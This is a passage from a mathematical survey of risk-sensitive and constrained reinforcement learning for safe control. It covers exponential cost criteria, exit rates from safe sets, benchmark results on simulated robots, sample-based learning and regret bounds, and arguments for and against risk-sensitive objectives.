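If $b=25$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\theta=0.5$, the certainty equivalent must be at most $25-5.99=19.0$. When unsafe steps occur independently and rarely, their number in a run is approximately Poisson with mean $m$, and its certainty equivalent is $m(e^\theta-1)/\theta=1.297m$. The average can therefore be at most 14.65 unsafe steps per run. At this average, the true probability of 25 or more is about 0.9%, compared with the guaranteed bound of 5%. A designer who knew the exact distribution could allow an average of 17.4 and still meet the 5% bound.

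The exponential limit becomes much tighter if harm comes in bursts. If unsafe steps arrive five at a time, it allows an average of only 4.25 per run, whereas a mean limit of 25 still allows 25. The exponential limit also controls costs far above the budget $b$. Its bound on the probability of reaching a given cost is smaller by a factor of $e^{\theta k}$ at $b+k$ than at $b$, so in this example the probability of a cost of 35 or more is at most 0.034%. A probability limit at 25 gives no tighter bound at 35 than at 25.

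The limit is achievable only if the risk parameter $\theta$ is at least 0.12. With these values of $b$ and $\delta$, the right side of the requirement is negative for any smaller $\theta$, but the certainty equivalent of $C$ can't be negative because $C$ is never negative.

An exponential limit loses one of the advantages that the exponential has as an objective. With a price on $\mathbb{E}[e^{\theta C}]$, a controller that has already incurred a safety cost $s$ has to maximise

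$$\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{rest}}]-\lambda e^{\theta s}\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\theta C_{\text{rest}}}\big].$$

The effective weight on safety is $\lambda e^{\theta s}$, where $s$ is the past safety cost. At $\theta=0.5$, this weight doubles with every 1.4 units of $s$. The controller should therefore become more cautious as harm accumulates, and its policy has to depend on $s$. Past costs dropped out when the exponential was the whole objective, but they remain here because $e^{\theta s}$ multiplies only the safety term.

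According to *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (Granados and Pacheco, 2026), existing methods that improve a policy from samples by following the gradient of the exponential criterion make high-variance, numerically unstable updates.

### Staying in a safe set for as long as possible

On an infinite horizon, a limit on the probability of ever leaving a safe set may be impossible to meet. A diffusion with noise in every direction eventually leaves any bounded set, whatever the controller does. Policies still differ in how long they postpone the exit. If $\tau$ is the time of the first exit, then under a stationary policy

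$$P(\tau>T)\approx \text{constant}\times e^{-\beta T}$$

for large $T$, and the designer can look for the policy with the lowest exit rate $\beta$.

For a finite chain, keep only the transition probabilities between states in the safe set $D$. Repeated multiplication by this smaller matrix gives the probability of still being in $D$, so the probability shrinks like $\rho^T$, where $\rho$ is the matrix's largest eigenvalue and $\beta=-\log\rho$. The best policy solves

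$$\rho\,\psi(x)=\max_u\sum_{y\in D}P(y\mid x,u)\,\psi(y).$$

This is the eigenvalue equation of risk-sensitive control with $\theta=-1$ and a running cost that is zero inside $D$ and infinite outside. The factor $e^{\theta c}$ is then 1 inside $D$ and 0 outside, so $\mathbb{E}[e^{\theta C}]$ is the probability of not having left $D$. Biswas and Borkar briefly mention this reduction as a further application of the theory.

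For diffusions, Arapostathis and Borkar (2020), in *A variational characterization of the optimal exit rate for controlled diffusions*, set out the corresponding equation. It has a positive solution $\Psi$ that falls to zero at the boundary of $D$. Writing $W=-\log\Psi$ and taking $\varepsilon=1$ turns it into

$$\beta=\min_u\Big[\tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}(a\,D^2W)+f\cdot DW\Big]-\tfrac12\,|\sigma^{\mathsf T}DW|^2 .$$

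This equation differs from the ergodic HJB equation for exponential cost only in having no running cost and a negative sign on the squared gradient. Because of the sign, the disturbance in the equivalent game is a helper instead of an opponent. It pushes the state away from the boundary, and $\beta$ is the lowest long-run average of $\frac12|v|^2$ needed to keep the state in $D$ forever. Arapostathis and Borkar show that the system with this push added behaves like the original system conditioned on never leaving $D$.

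They assume that $D$ is bounded with a smooth boundary, the action set is compact and the noise acts in every direction. The lowest exit rate is then the same from every starting point in $D$, and a stationary policy achieves it if and only if it takes an optimal action in the equation at almost every point. Policies that use the history cannot achieve a lower rate. *On the link between infinite horizon control and quasi-stationary distributions* (2016) proves a similar result for a controlled population at risk of extinction.

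The ship whose speed cannot exceed 1 is a good example, because its growth rate was infinite for every positive $\theta$. Suppose it has to stay within 3 units of its target. If it drifts without control, its exit rate is $\pi^2/72\approx0.137$, so it typically stays inside for about 7 units of time. The best policy is to steer towards the target at full speed, which lowers the exit rate to $(1-\kappa^2)/2$, where $\kappa$ is the positive solution of $\tanh(3\kappa)=\kappa$. This rate is about 0.0051, so the ship typically stays inside for about 200 units of time. If it may stray up to 6 units from its target, the time rises to about 81,000.

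A negative $\theta$ is the risk-seeking case, and minimising the exit rate can lead to a reckless choice. Suppose a vehicle can go to one of two shelters. Reaching the first is safe, but a vehicle there has a 1% chance of an accident each day. Reaching the second carries a 99% chance of an accident, but the daily chance there is only 0.9%. The second shelter has the lower exit rate, yet it gives the better chance of survival only after more than 4,500 days, when that chance is about $10^{-20}$ for both. A designer who knows how long the mission lasts can avoid this by maximising the probability of surviving that long, using ordinary dynamic programming with a policy that depends on the time left.

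Learning algorithms can use a softer version of the same idea. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) converts constraint violations into a lower probability that the run continues, so a violation puts later rewards at risk without necessarily ending the run.

### Tests on simulated robots

Most recent experiments use Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks. In its navigation tasks, a robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push objects while avoiding hazards. In its locomotion tasks, the robot has to move without exceeding a speed limit. Violations generally add 1 to the safety cost at each step, and the total is usually limited to 25 for a run of up to 1,000 steps.

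In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026; Cody Fleming, not Wendell Fleming) measured how five standard algorithms behave in their worst runs. All five limit the mean safety cost. Three combine the Lagrangian with the general-purpose learning algorithms SAC, TRPO and PPO, and the other two are Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) and the later FOCOPS. Tetteh and Fleming trained each algorithm three or four times on PointGoal1, in which a simple robot has to reach goals among hazards, and ran each trained policy for 100 episodes.

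| Algorithm | Return | Mean safety cost | Mean of the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| TRPO with Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO with Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |

Only CPO met the limit it was trained for, but it lost almost all its return, and its worst runs still had costs more than five times the budget.

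Tetteh and Fleming then tried stronger constraints on the same task. Some configurations estimated which states were still safe, and some included the robot's remaining budget in the state. Others raised the penalty on violations in response to the worst recent runs, or learned the distribution of future safety cost and penalised its upper tail. None brought the average over the worst tenth of runs within the budget. As the penalties grew, the return fell towards zero, while that average stayed above about 130. In other navigation tasks, the worst runs accumulated violations over much of their length, more like chain B's long bad spells than a single accident.

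The locomotion tasks were easier. OQ-SAC, which penalises the upper quarter of the predicted distribution of safety cost, kept the average of the worst tenth of safety costs within 25 in every training run on three of four tasks. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, it had a return of 2,868 and no safety cost. SAC with the Lagrangian had a return of 3,255, but a mean safety cost of 308 and a worst-tenth average of 597.

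However, a variant of OQ-SAC that penalised the mean instead of the tail was just as safe on the two tasks where the two versions were compared, so the tail penalty wasn't what made the difference. On one of these tasks, Hopper, the variant also had a higher return (1,246 against 877). SAC with the Lagrangian also met the tail limit on both tasks, in single training runs, when its mean target was 10 or 5 instead of 25. A strict enough limit on the mean will always meet the tail limit, since a mean of 2.5 guarantees a worst-tenth average of 25 or less. A running robot can reach a mean that low by staying just under the speed limit, but a robot among hazards may have to give up its task to do so.

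Moghimi and Ávila Pires had more success with navigation. Their method, UCP, gives the robot its remaining budget and penalises only the excess over the budget, so the constraint is $\mathbb{E}[(C-b)^+]\le0$, relaxed by a small tolerance. UCP also learns the distribution of future rewards and costs instead of their means. One version trains with random budgets between 0 and 30, so the designer can set the budget after training, and another trains for a single budget. Moghimi and Ávila Pires compared each with an otherwise identical version that limits the mean cost. The task, CarGoal1, is similar to PointGoal1 but uses a car-like robot. Each row below averages five training runs, with 1,000 test episodes each.

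| Constraint, with a budget of 25 | Return | Mean safety cost | Episodes over budget | Mean cost of those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, trained for many budgets | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
| Excess, trained for many budgets | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |
| Mean, trained for one budget | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% | 53.6 |
| Excess, trained for one budget | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |

Both policies with a limit on the mean satisfied it but still exceeded the budget in about a third of episodes. Limiting the excess over the budget cut violations by three quarters and lowered the return by only 2% when training covered many budgets. When training covered one budget, limiting the excess nearly eliminated violations but lowered the return by 18%.

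These figures also bound the CVaR. Putting $z=b$ in the formula for CVaR as a minimum gives

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)\ \le\ b+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-b)^+\big].$$

The worst tenth of episodes therefore averages at most about 31 for the excess-limited policy trained for many budgets, and 25.6 for the one trained for a single budget. This doesn't contradict Tetteh and Fleming's measurements, because they tested neither UCP nor CarGoal1. But it suggests that the failures they measured on PointGoal1 may be due to the algorithms as much as to the hazards.

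In *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025) apply the risk measure to the cost of each step instead of the cost of a whole run. Their theory covers every optimized certainty equivalent, including the exponential one, but their experiments use only CVaR. They added random noise to the robot's actions and compared their method with PPO trained without constraints. The table gives averages over the last ten test episodes.

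| Task | Safety cost, PPO | Safety cost, CVaR limit | Return, PPO | Return, CVaR limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 151 | 0 | 24.3 | 2.6 |
| Circle | 207 | 0 | 60.2 | 39.2 |
| Goal | 45 | 0 | 21.9 | 13.6 |
| Push | 38 | 0 | 0.9 | 2.4 |

The constrained robot had no violations in any task. Its return fell by 38% on Goal and by 89% on Button, where it barely performed the task, but rose on Push. Ten episodes is a small sample, however. A policy that violates the constraint in a quarter of its episodes would still have a 5.6% chance of completing ten without a violation.

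In these navigation tasks, the CVaR limit is equivalent to a strict limit on the mean. Each step's safety cost is 0 or 1, so if a share $p$ of the time is unsafe, the CVaR at level $\alpha$ is $p/\alpha$, or 1 if $p$ exceeds $\alpha$. Any limit $k$ below 1 therefore requires $p\le\alpha k$. The result agrees with Tetteh and Fleming's finding that low mean targets can produce safe runs. Lee and colleagues also tested locomotion tasks, where the limit applies to the robot's speed, which varies continuously. In those tasks, the CVaR depends on how extreme the violations are.

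### Safety while the robot is still learning

All these figures describe finished policies. During training, the Lagrangian method gives no guarantee about the safety cost of any particular policy. In one of Tetteh and Fleming's runs on Ant, a four-legged robot, the return of a version with an adjustable penalty weight fell from 2,715 after 688,000 steps to $-628$ at the end of training. CPO is designed to meet its limit on mean safety cost after every update, but it estimates its bounds from samples, and early estimates can be poor.

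The convergence theorems apply only in the long run. For CVaR limits on total cost, *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) cites a 2018 proof by Yinlam Chow and co-authors that their algorithm converges to a locally optimal policy, under assumptions about sampling and approximation. Lee and colleagues prove that their algorithm gets close to a point where small changes to the penalty weight and the CVaR threshold bring no improvement, assuming that the underlying learning algorithm comes close to the best policy in every round. Neither result limits the number of violations before convergence.

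Exploration can also conflict with safety. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that risk-averse learners tend to explore too cautiously and settle on poor policies. It proposes collecting data with a second policy that uses optimistic estimates of both reward and safety cost. OQ-SAC also collects data this way, after 10,000 steps of random actions. The robot therefore deliberately tries actions that may be unsafe, which is harmless in a simulator but may not be on a real machine.

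Keeping a reinforcement learner safe from its first step requires prior knowledge of the system. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* describes a 2025 method that places a shield between the learner and the system to keep the probability of reaching unsafe states within a limit. If the designer knows the part of the dynamics that determines safety, the shield guarantees safety and still allows the best policy that meets the limit.

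The designer can check a trained policy before using it. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) trains a robot under a CVaR limit and then analyses which states the trained policy can reach. Testing alone takes many runs when violations are rare. A hundred episodes without a violation show with 95% confidence only that the probability of a violation is below 3%. Showing that it is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 such episodes.

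## Learning a risk-sensitive policy from samples

A learner that doesn't know the transition probabilities cannot compute the averages in the eigenvalue equation, so it has to estimate them from the transitions it observes. This is harder for the exponential criterion than for the mean, because a few rare, high-cost outcomes can account for most of the average.

### Q-learning for the growth rate

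For each state $x$ and action $u$, ordinary Q-learning stores an estimate $Q(x,u)$ of the cost of taking $u$ in $x$ and acting optimally afterwards, and updates it after each transition. Replacing the expected cost with a certainty equivalent in this procedure does not work. The certainty equivalent of a single observed value is the value itself, so averaging such samples gives the ordinary mean. The learner has to average exponentials before taking the logarithm.

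Borkar (2002), in *Q-learning for risk-sensitive control*, does this for finite Markov chains. With $\rho=e^{\theta\Lambda}$, the target values satisfy

$$Q(x,u)=\frac{e^{\theta c(x,u)}}{\rho}\sum_yP(y\mid x,u)\,\min_vQ(y,v),$$

and $\psi(x)=\min_uQ(x,u)$ solves the eigenvalue equation. Since the learner doesn't know $\rho$, the algorithm uses the current entry for a fixed reference pair $(x_0,u_0)$ in its place:

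1. Start with positive entries in the table.
2. In state $x$, take an action $u$ and observe the cost $c$ and the next state $y$.
3. Compute the sample $e^{\theta c}\min_vQ(y,v)/Q(x_0,u_0)$.
4. Move $Q(x,u)$ a fraction $a$ of the way towards this sample, leave the other entries alone, and continue from $y$.

The division keeps the entries from growing or shrinking exponentially, as the rescaling does in relative value iteration. Once the entries converge, $Q(x_0,u_0)$ equals $\rho$, so the optimal growth rate is $(\log \rho)/\theta$.

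For the machine that is either good or worn, with $\theta=0.5$ and "good, run" as the reference pair, the entries settle at the values found earlier from the eigenvalue equation, such as 2.188 for running a good machine. When a good machine runs, the sample is 1 if it stays good and 3.377 if it wears out. These outcomes are equally likely, so the samples average 2.188 and the expected change in the entry is zero.

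Borkar proves that the algorithm converges to the solution with probability one. Biswas and Borkar give conditions on the step sizes and the sampling. The step sizes $a$ must have an infinite sum, so that the learner can correct any initial error, and their squares must have a finite sum, so that the noise dies out. A step size of $1/n$ at the $n$th visit to a pair meets both conditions. The learner must also keep trying every action in every state, often enough that no pair's share of the visits shrinks to zero. Most of Borkar's proof determines the long-run behavior of the differential equation that the updates follow on average. The theorem does not give a rate of convergence.

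A table also becomes too large when there are many states. *A Learning Algorithm for Risk-Sensitive Cost* replaces it with a linear function of chosen features, proves convergence and extends the method to continuous states. Approximating exponentials requires care, however, because a least-squares fit mostly fits the states with the worst prospects, whose values are much larger, and because an estimate of zero or less has no logarithm.

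### Following the gradient of a policy

A policy-gradient method adjusts the parameters $\phi$ of a randomised policy $\pi_\phi(u\mid x)$. For a finite chain whose states all communicate, differentiating the eigenvalue gives

$$\frac{\partial\Lambda}{\partial\phi}=\frac1\theta\,\tilde{\mathbb{E}}\Big[\frac{\partial}{\partial\phi}\log\pi_\phi(u\mid x)\Big],$$

where $\tilde{\mathbb{E}}$ is the long-run average under the twisted kernel, which describes the runs that contribute most of the exponential average. Under the policy's own distribution, the average in brackets would be zero. It differs from zero when some actions are more common in the runs that matter, and a step against the gradient makes those actions less likely. The derivative involves only the policy, which the learner knows. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradient Search* (2018) gives this as the reason why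 policy-gradient methods can work from simulated transitions without the transition probabilities.

In the earlier example, option S always costs 12, while option R costs 10 with probability 0.999 and 1,000 otherwise. If a policy chooses between them with equal probability at every step and $\theta=0.01$, R makes up 95% of the choices under the twisted kernel. The derivative of the risk-sensitive cost with respect to the log-odds of choosing R is $(0.953-0.5)/0.01\approx45$. Because this is positive, the learner should choose R less often.

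But the learner observes ordinary runs, so it has to recover the twisted average by weighting each run by its exponential cost. In *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for the Risk-Sensitive Exponential Cost MDP*, Moharrami, Murthy and colleagues (2022) derive a gradient formula that uses only the states, actions and costs along sample paths. They point out that standard stochastic-approximation theory is enough for the ordinary average cost but cannot be used to exploit this formula.

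Sampling can work very badly in Chain B, the two-state example with long bad spells. At $\theta=1$, with the growth rate of 0.9064 subtracted from each step's cost, each further bad step in a return cycle has probability 0.91 and multiplies the exponential by $e^{0.0936}$. The product of these two numbers is just below 1, so the exponential has a finite mean. For its square, the corresponding product is $0.91\,e^{0.187}\approx1.10$, so the variance is infinite.

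Moharrami and colleagues instead minimise a truncated and smoothed version of the cost. They prove that, under mild assumptions, this version approximates the true cost and its gradient uniformly over the policies. They also give conditions under which a sequence of truncations solves the original problem.

### Samples that miss the accident

A learner that tries R 1,000 times has a 37% chance of never seeing the accident. In that case it estimates the certainty equivalent as 10 and prefers R to S, although the true value at $\theta=0.01$ is 314. With one accident in the sample the estimate is exactly right, and with two it is 381. Missing the accident has a much smaller effect on the estimated mean, which is 10 instead of 10.99.

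The same sample can also reverse the sign of the estimated policy gradient. If the sample contains no accident, R looks slightly better than S, and the estimated derivative is $-0.5$ instead of 45, so the learner chooses R more often.

The standard deviation of $e^{\theta C}$ under R is 30 times its mean, so it takes about 90,000 samples to reduce the standard error to 10% of the mean, which corresponds to an error of about 10 in the certainty equivalent. For the mean cost, 1,000 samples give a standard error of about 1.

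Sampling complete runs makes estimation even harder, because the relative variance compounds with run length. In chain A, each step independently has a 10% chance of a cost of 1. At $\theta=1$, estimating the average exponential of the total cost over 100 steps to within 10%, and so the growth rate to within 0.001, takes nearly five billion runs. A learner that uses the independence of the steps can pool them and reach the same accuracy with about 194,000 steps, or fewer than 2,000 runs. Q-learning has a similar advantage because it combines estimates of single transitions, so it does not need an entire costly run to occur.

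### Regret and the length of a run

Researchers measure a learner's performance by its regret, the total amount by which its policies fall short of the best one. Fei, Yang and colleagues (2020) gave the first regret analysis for the exponential criterion in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*. They consider runs of $H$ steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, $S$ states and $A$ actions, and a learner that takes $T$ steps in total. The regret of a run is the difference in certainty equivalent between the best policy and the learner's, in units of reward. Their risk parameter may have either sign, to cover both risk aversion and risk seeking, and $\theta$ here is its absolute value.

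Their algorithms are optimistic, which means they rate rarely tried actions as better than the estimates from the data. For a risk-averse learner, this means subtracting a bonus from the estimated exponential, because a lower exponential is better. The learner therefore tries actions whose dangers are still unknown. Low regret limits the total shortfall but does not make individual trials safe.

An earlier regret bound for risk-sensitive Q-learning contains a factor that grows like $e^{\theta H^2}$. *Exponential Bellman Equation and Improved Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Fei, Yang and colleagues, 2021) traces this factor to the analysis and to overly large exploration bonuses. The earlier proof converted exponentials back to rewards at every step, which could magnify an error by $e^{\theta H}$ each time. The new proof tracks the error in the exponential itself,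 where a step with reward $r$ magnifies it only by $e^{\theta r}$, and converts back once at the end. The new bonuses shrink both as the learner gains experience and as fewer steps remain.

Hu and Leung (2023), in *A Tighter Problem-Dependent Regret Bound for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, restate the results in a common notation. Apart from constants and logarithms, each bound is $\sqrt{SAT}$ times one of these factors:

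| | Factor | H = 10 | H = 50 | H = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound for any algorithm | $(e^{\theta(H-1)/2}-1)/\theta$ | 5.7 | 106 | 1,400 |
| Upper bound, 2021 | $H(e^{\theta H}-1)/\theta$ | 172 | 74,000 | 22 million |
| Upper bound, 2020 | $e^{\theta(H^2+H)}$ times the 2021 factor | 10 million | about 10¹¹⁶ | about 10⁴⁴⁶ |

The numbers are for $\theta=0.1$. Regret cannot exceed $T$, so an upper bound is informative only when $T$ exceeds $SA$ times the square of the bound's factor. For the 2021 bound at $H=100$, this takes about $5\times10^{14}$ steps per state–action pair.

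The lower bound means that no algorithm can remove the exponential entirely. In the hardest problems with $H=100$, reducing the average regret to 0.1 per step takes about 200 million steps per state–action pair, ignoring the constant. The same formula gives about 250,000 as $\theta\to0$. The 2020 paper notes that the exponential is not an effect of scale, because the certainty equivalent lies between 0 and $H$ for every $\theta$.

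A simple example shows where the exponential comes from. Suppose an option costs $H$ with probability $e^{-\theta H}$ and nothing otherwise. Its certainty equivalent is about $(\log2)/\theta$. At $\theta=0.1$ and $H=100$, this is 6.9, but the cost occurs about once in 22,000 runs. Until the learner sees that cost, it cannot distinguish the option from one that costs nothing. Fei and colleagues likewise prove the lower bound with a problem that reduces to repeated choices between a few options with unknown distributions.

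Hu and Leung narrow the gap between the upper and lower bounds with an algorithm that improves the general upper bound by a factor of $\sqrt H$ and, in a large class of problems, matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. Its regret depends on how much the exponential of the future value varies between possible next states, measured by the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean. They also prove a lower bound that depends on this ratio, so the dependence is unavoidable. For R, the ratio is the factor of 30 above. It would peak at about 71 if the accident's probability were 0.00005, and fall if the accident were rarer than that.

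### What this means when the run never ends

All the factors in the table tend to infinity with $H$. Shrinking $\theta$ in proportion to $1/H$ only slows their growth. The finite-horizon theorems therefore give no guarantee for a system that never stops. The growth rate may still be learnable, because the lower bound covers problems in which an early choice can determine the cost of the whole remaining run, whereas a chain whose states all communicate eventually recovers from any state.

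Chain B's growth rate at $\theta=1$ depends almost entirely on the probability of leaving the bad state. A learner that counts transitions and computes the eigenvalue from its estimates needs about 99,000 steps in the bad state to get the growth rate to within 0.001. It collects these in about a million steps of operation, even though the return cycles have infinite variance. The estimate relies on the two-state model to predict long spells in the bad state that the learner may never have seen. If the probability of leaving fell as a spell went on, the prediction would be too optimistic.

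The difficulty remains when a single rare transition is very costly, as in R, because no amount of data on other transitions reveals its probability. Recent work directly studies how many samples infinite-horizon problems require. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) derives bounds for the nested discounted criterion when the learner can simulate a transition from any state and action. *Finite Time Analysis of Risk-Sensitive RL via Noisy Power Iteration* treats learning as power iteration with errors.

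### Sampling from the tilted process

A learner with a simulator can use importance sampling to make high-cost outcomes more common and correct for the change. It draws each run from an altered model and multiplies the result by the ratio of the run's probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. This leaves the expected value of the estimate unchanged and may greatly reduce its variance.

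Suppose the simulator for R produces the accident half the time. The exponential of an accident then gets the weight $0.001/0.5$, and that of an ordinary outcome gets $0.999/0.5$. The weighted values are 44.1 and 2.2, and their average is the correct 23.1. About 80 samples give the accuracy that took 90,000 before. If the simulator instead produces the accident with probability 0.952, which is the accident's share of the average exponential, both weighted values equal 23.1 and a single sample is enough.

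Fleming describes the same result for diffusions. A suitable change of drift reduces the variance to zero, but computing it requires the expectation that the simulation is meant to estimate. Choosing the drift that minimises the variance is a risk-sensitive control problem with a penalty for altering the drift. Paul Dupuis and Hui Wang avoid solving this problem exactly. When the noise is weak, they use functions that satisfy the equation of the limiting game only as an inequality, up to a small error, and these still give nearly optimal changes of drift. With a co-author, they applied the method to rare overflows in queues.

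For a finite chain on an infinite horizon, the twisted kernel describes the ideal altered process. For a diffusion, that process has drift $f+a\,D\log\psi$. Hmedi, Arapostathis and Pang call it the ground state diffusion in *On the Global Convergence of Relative Value Iteration for Infinite-Horizon Risk-Sensitive Control*. In their example with explicit formulas, the system has drift $-3x$, noise of intensity 1 and running cost $4x^2$, with $\theta=1$. The solution is $\psi=e^{x^2}$ with a growth rate of 1, and the altered drift is $-x$, so the state wanders farther from zero.

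In this example, the average exponential under the original drift is finite on every horizon, but the variance of a sample is infinite for runs longer than about 0.91 units of time. Sampling from the altered process gives

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[e^{\int_0^T4x_t^2dt}\Big]=e^{T}\,\psi(x_0)\,\tilde{\mathbb{E}}\big[e^{-x_T^2}\big],$$

where only the final position is random. Starting at zero, about 16 runs reduce the standard error to 10% of the average, however long the runs are.

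A learner doesn't know $\psi$ in advance, but it can use its current estimate. Correcting by probability ratios keeps the average right even if the estimate is poor, though the variance may then be large. Computing these ratios requires a model of the part of the system that the method alters. The method cannot replace experience on a real machine, because an operator can't cause accidents at will or correct for an unknown probability.

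### Relative entropy from a reference policy

Many reinforcement learning methods penalise a policy for departing from a reference policy. Their objective also leads to the logarithm of an average exponential, but implies a different attitude to risk.

Take a single decision in which action $u$ gives the reward $r(u)$ and the reference policy chooses it with probability $\pi_0(u)$. The learner looks for the policy $q$ that maximises the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the relative entropy from $\pi_0$. Let

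$$Z=\sum_u\pi_0(u)\,e^{r(u)/\beta},\qquad q^*(u)=\frac{\pi_0(u)\,e^{r(u)/\beta}}{Z}.$$

With the reward in place of the cost and $\beta=1/\theta$, the identity behind the bound for a wrong model becomes

$$\sum_uq(u)\,r(u)-\beta R(q\,\|\,\pi_0)=\beta\log Z-\beta R(q\,\|\,q^*).$$

The last relative entropy is zero for $q=q^*$ and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore $q^*$, and its value is

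$$\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big].$$

Here, however, the learner itself changes the probabilities to its own advantage. For large $\beta$, the value is approximately the mean reward under the reference policy plus $1/(2\beta)$ times the variance, so a higher variance raises the value.

Suppose the reference policy chooses equally between two actions, with rewards 0 and 10, and $\beta=2$. The value is 8.63, compared with 5 if both actions give 5. The learner benefits from the spread because it can choose the better action, which it does 99.3% of the time. If an opponent could change the same probabilities at the same price, the value would be

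$$-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]=1.37 .$$

Only this second formula expresses risk aversion.

The distinction also matters over several steps. If the penalty applies only to the choice of actions, the best value satisfies

$$V(x)=\beta\log\sum_u\pi_0(u\mid x)\exp\Big[\frac1\beta\Big(r(x,u)+\sum_yP(y\mid x,u)V(y)\Big)\Big].$$

The learner takes an exponential average over actions but an ordinary average over next states. It is therefore risk-neutral towards randomness in its environment, and gives the same value to an action whose reward is 0 or 10 on the toss of a coin as to one whose reward is always 5. If the exponential average mistakenly included next states as well, the learner would value the coin toss at 8.63, as though it could influence how the coin lands.

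### Caution and exploration in language models

Developers commonly fine-tune language models with such a penalty. The reference policy is the model before fine-tuning, an action is a complete answer, and the reward is a score for that answer. Suppose a correct answer to a mathematics problem scores 1, an incorrect one scores 0, and the reference model is right 5% of the time. The optimal policy is then right 99.9% of the time with $\beta=0.1$, but only 12.5% of the time with $\beta=1$. The penalty limits how much the model changes, but it does not make the model averse to a wide spread of scores.

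A developer could add a risk preference by training the model to maximise $\frac1k\log\mathbb{E}[e^{kr}]$, where $r$ is the reward and the expectation is over the model's own answers. A positive $k$ makes the objective risk-seeking and a negative $k$ makes it risk-averse. The table shows how strongly each objective pushes the model to improve on a problem, relative to maximising the average reward.

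| Current chance of a correct answer | Risk-seeking, k = 3 | Risk-averse, k = −3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.3 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 95% | 0.33 | 3.3 |

Training with the risk-seeking objective puts more weight on problems that the model rarely solves, which helps exploration, while training with the risk-averse objective focuses on removing the last failures from problems that the model usually solves, which favors caution. Readers can therefore infer little about a language model's safety from a report of "risk-sensitive" training unless they know the sign of $k$.

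The risk-seeking version also depends on rare samples, in this case successes. If the model writes eight answers to a problem it solves 5% of the time, there is a 66% chance that all eight are wrong. The rewards are then equal, so comparing them doesn't show the learner how to improve, whatever the value of $k$.

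## Arguments for and against risk-sensitive objectives in safe decision making

The case for using the exponential criterion in safety work rests on four premises:

1. The harms that matter most occur in rare runs, which the mean cost underweights.
2. The design model is wrong, but its errors amount to moderate changes in the probabilities of events that it already includes.
3. A criterion has to be consistent over time and let a designer compute the best policy.
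4. Someone can choose a sensible value of the risk parameter θ.

If all four premises hold, the exponential criterion has an advantage over the mean, worst-case planning and CVaR, but each premise is open to a serious objection.

### If the cost already measures harm

A utility is a number defined so that a rational decision maker ranks gambles by its average. If the costs are negated utilities, minimising their mean is correct by definition, and applying an exponential to them counts the badness of a disaster twice.

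Suppose the cost of a policy is the number of deaths it causes, and every death is equally bad. One policy carries a 1% chance of 100 deaths, so it causes one death on average. At $\theta=0.05$ per death, its certainty equivalent is 18.1 deaths, so a controller that minimises the exponential criterion would choose a policy that causes 18 deaths for certain over this one.

The reply is that engineers' costs are rarely utilities. They are repair bills, tracking errors or counts of unsafe steps, often chosen because they are easy to measure. Someone still has to decide how bad a total cost $C$ is. Minimising $\mathbb{E}[e^{\theta C}]$ is the same as maximising expected utility when the utility is $-e^{\theta C}$, so the exponential criterion is one way to decide this and is consistent with expected-utility theory. Whether it is a good way depends on the harm. The harm from deaths should probably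 grow in proportion to their number. The damage from a firm's losses may grow faster than the losses themselves, but it could jump at bankruptcy instead of growing exponentially.

A designer who wants to minimize the mean number of deaths may still find the risk-sensitive criterion useful, because the certainty equivalent also limits the mean when the model is wrong. This argument depends on the second premise.

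### Hazards outside the cost or the model

The bound for a wrong model covers only errors with finite relative entropy, so it excludes events to which the model assigns zero probability. It also does not protect against harms that the designer left out of the cost. Two policies with the same distribution of recorded cost get the same rating at every θ, even if only one of them causes such a harm.

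Raising $\theta$ can even increase a harm that the objective leaves out. Suppose the ship that holds its position damages a reef in proportion to its control effort, and the designer included the effort in the objective but not the damage. Switching from the risk-neutral policy to the optimal one at $\theta=0.96$ raises both the average control effort and the average damage fivefold.

The criterion can also guard against errors that the designer has good reason to rule out. In the example with 100 deaths, the certainty equivalent of 18.1 corresponds to an opponent who raises the chance of the accident from 1% to 60%. If thousands of comparable runs support the 1% figure, the designer has no need to guard against 60%. The exponential treats well-measured randomness and guesswork alike, so a designer who knows which parameters are uncertain may do better by varying only those.

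Defenders can answer that no criterion protects against a harm nobody has listed, and that a designer who suspects a hazard can add it to the model with a small probability. Dupuis and colleagues also mention that asking for a bound on a narrower class of costs can cover more kinds of model error. Designers still have to identify hazards with either remedy, but the second premise is reasonable for errors in the probabilities of known events.

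### Past losses and repeated choices

The exponential criterion is almost the only one that lets a designer work backwards without tracking past costs. The drawback is constant absolute risk aversion, meaning that the controller takes the same risks however much it has already lost. Suppose one firm has reserves of 5,000 and another has 900. Both must choose between the earlier options S, a sure cost of 12, and R, which costs 10 but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of costing 1,000. A cost of 1,000 would bankrupt only the second firm, yet both firms make the same choice at a given θ.

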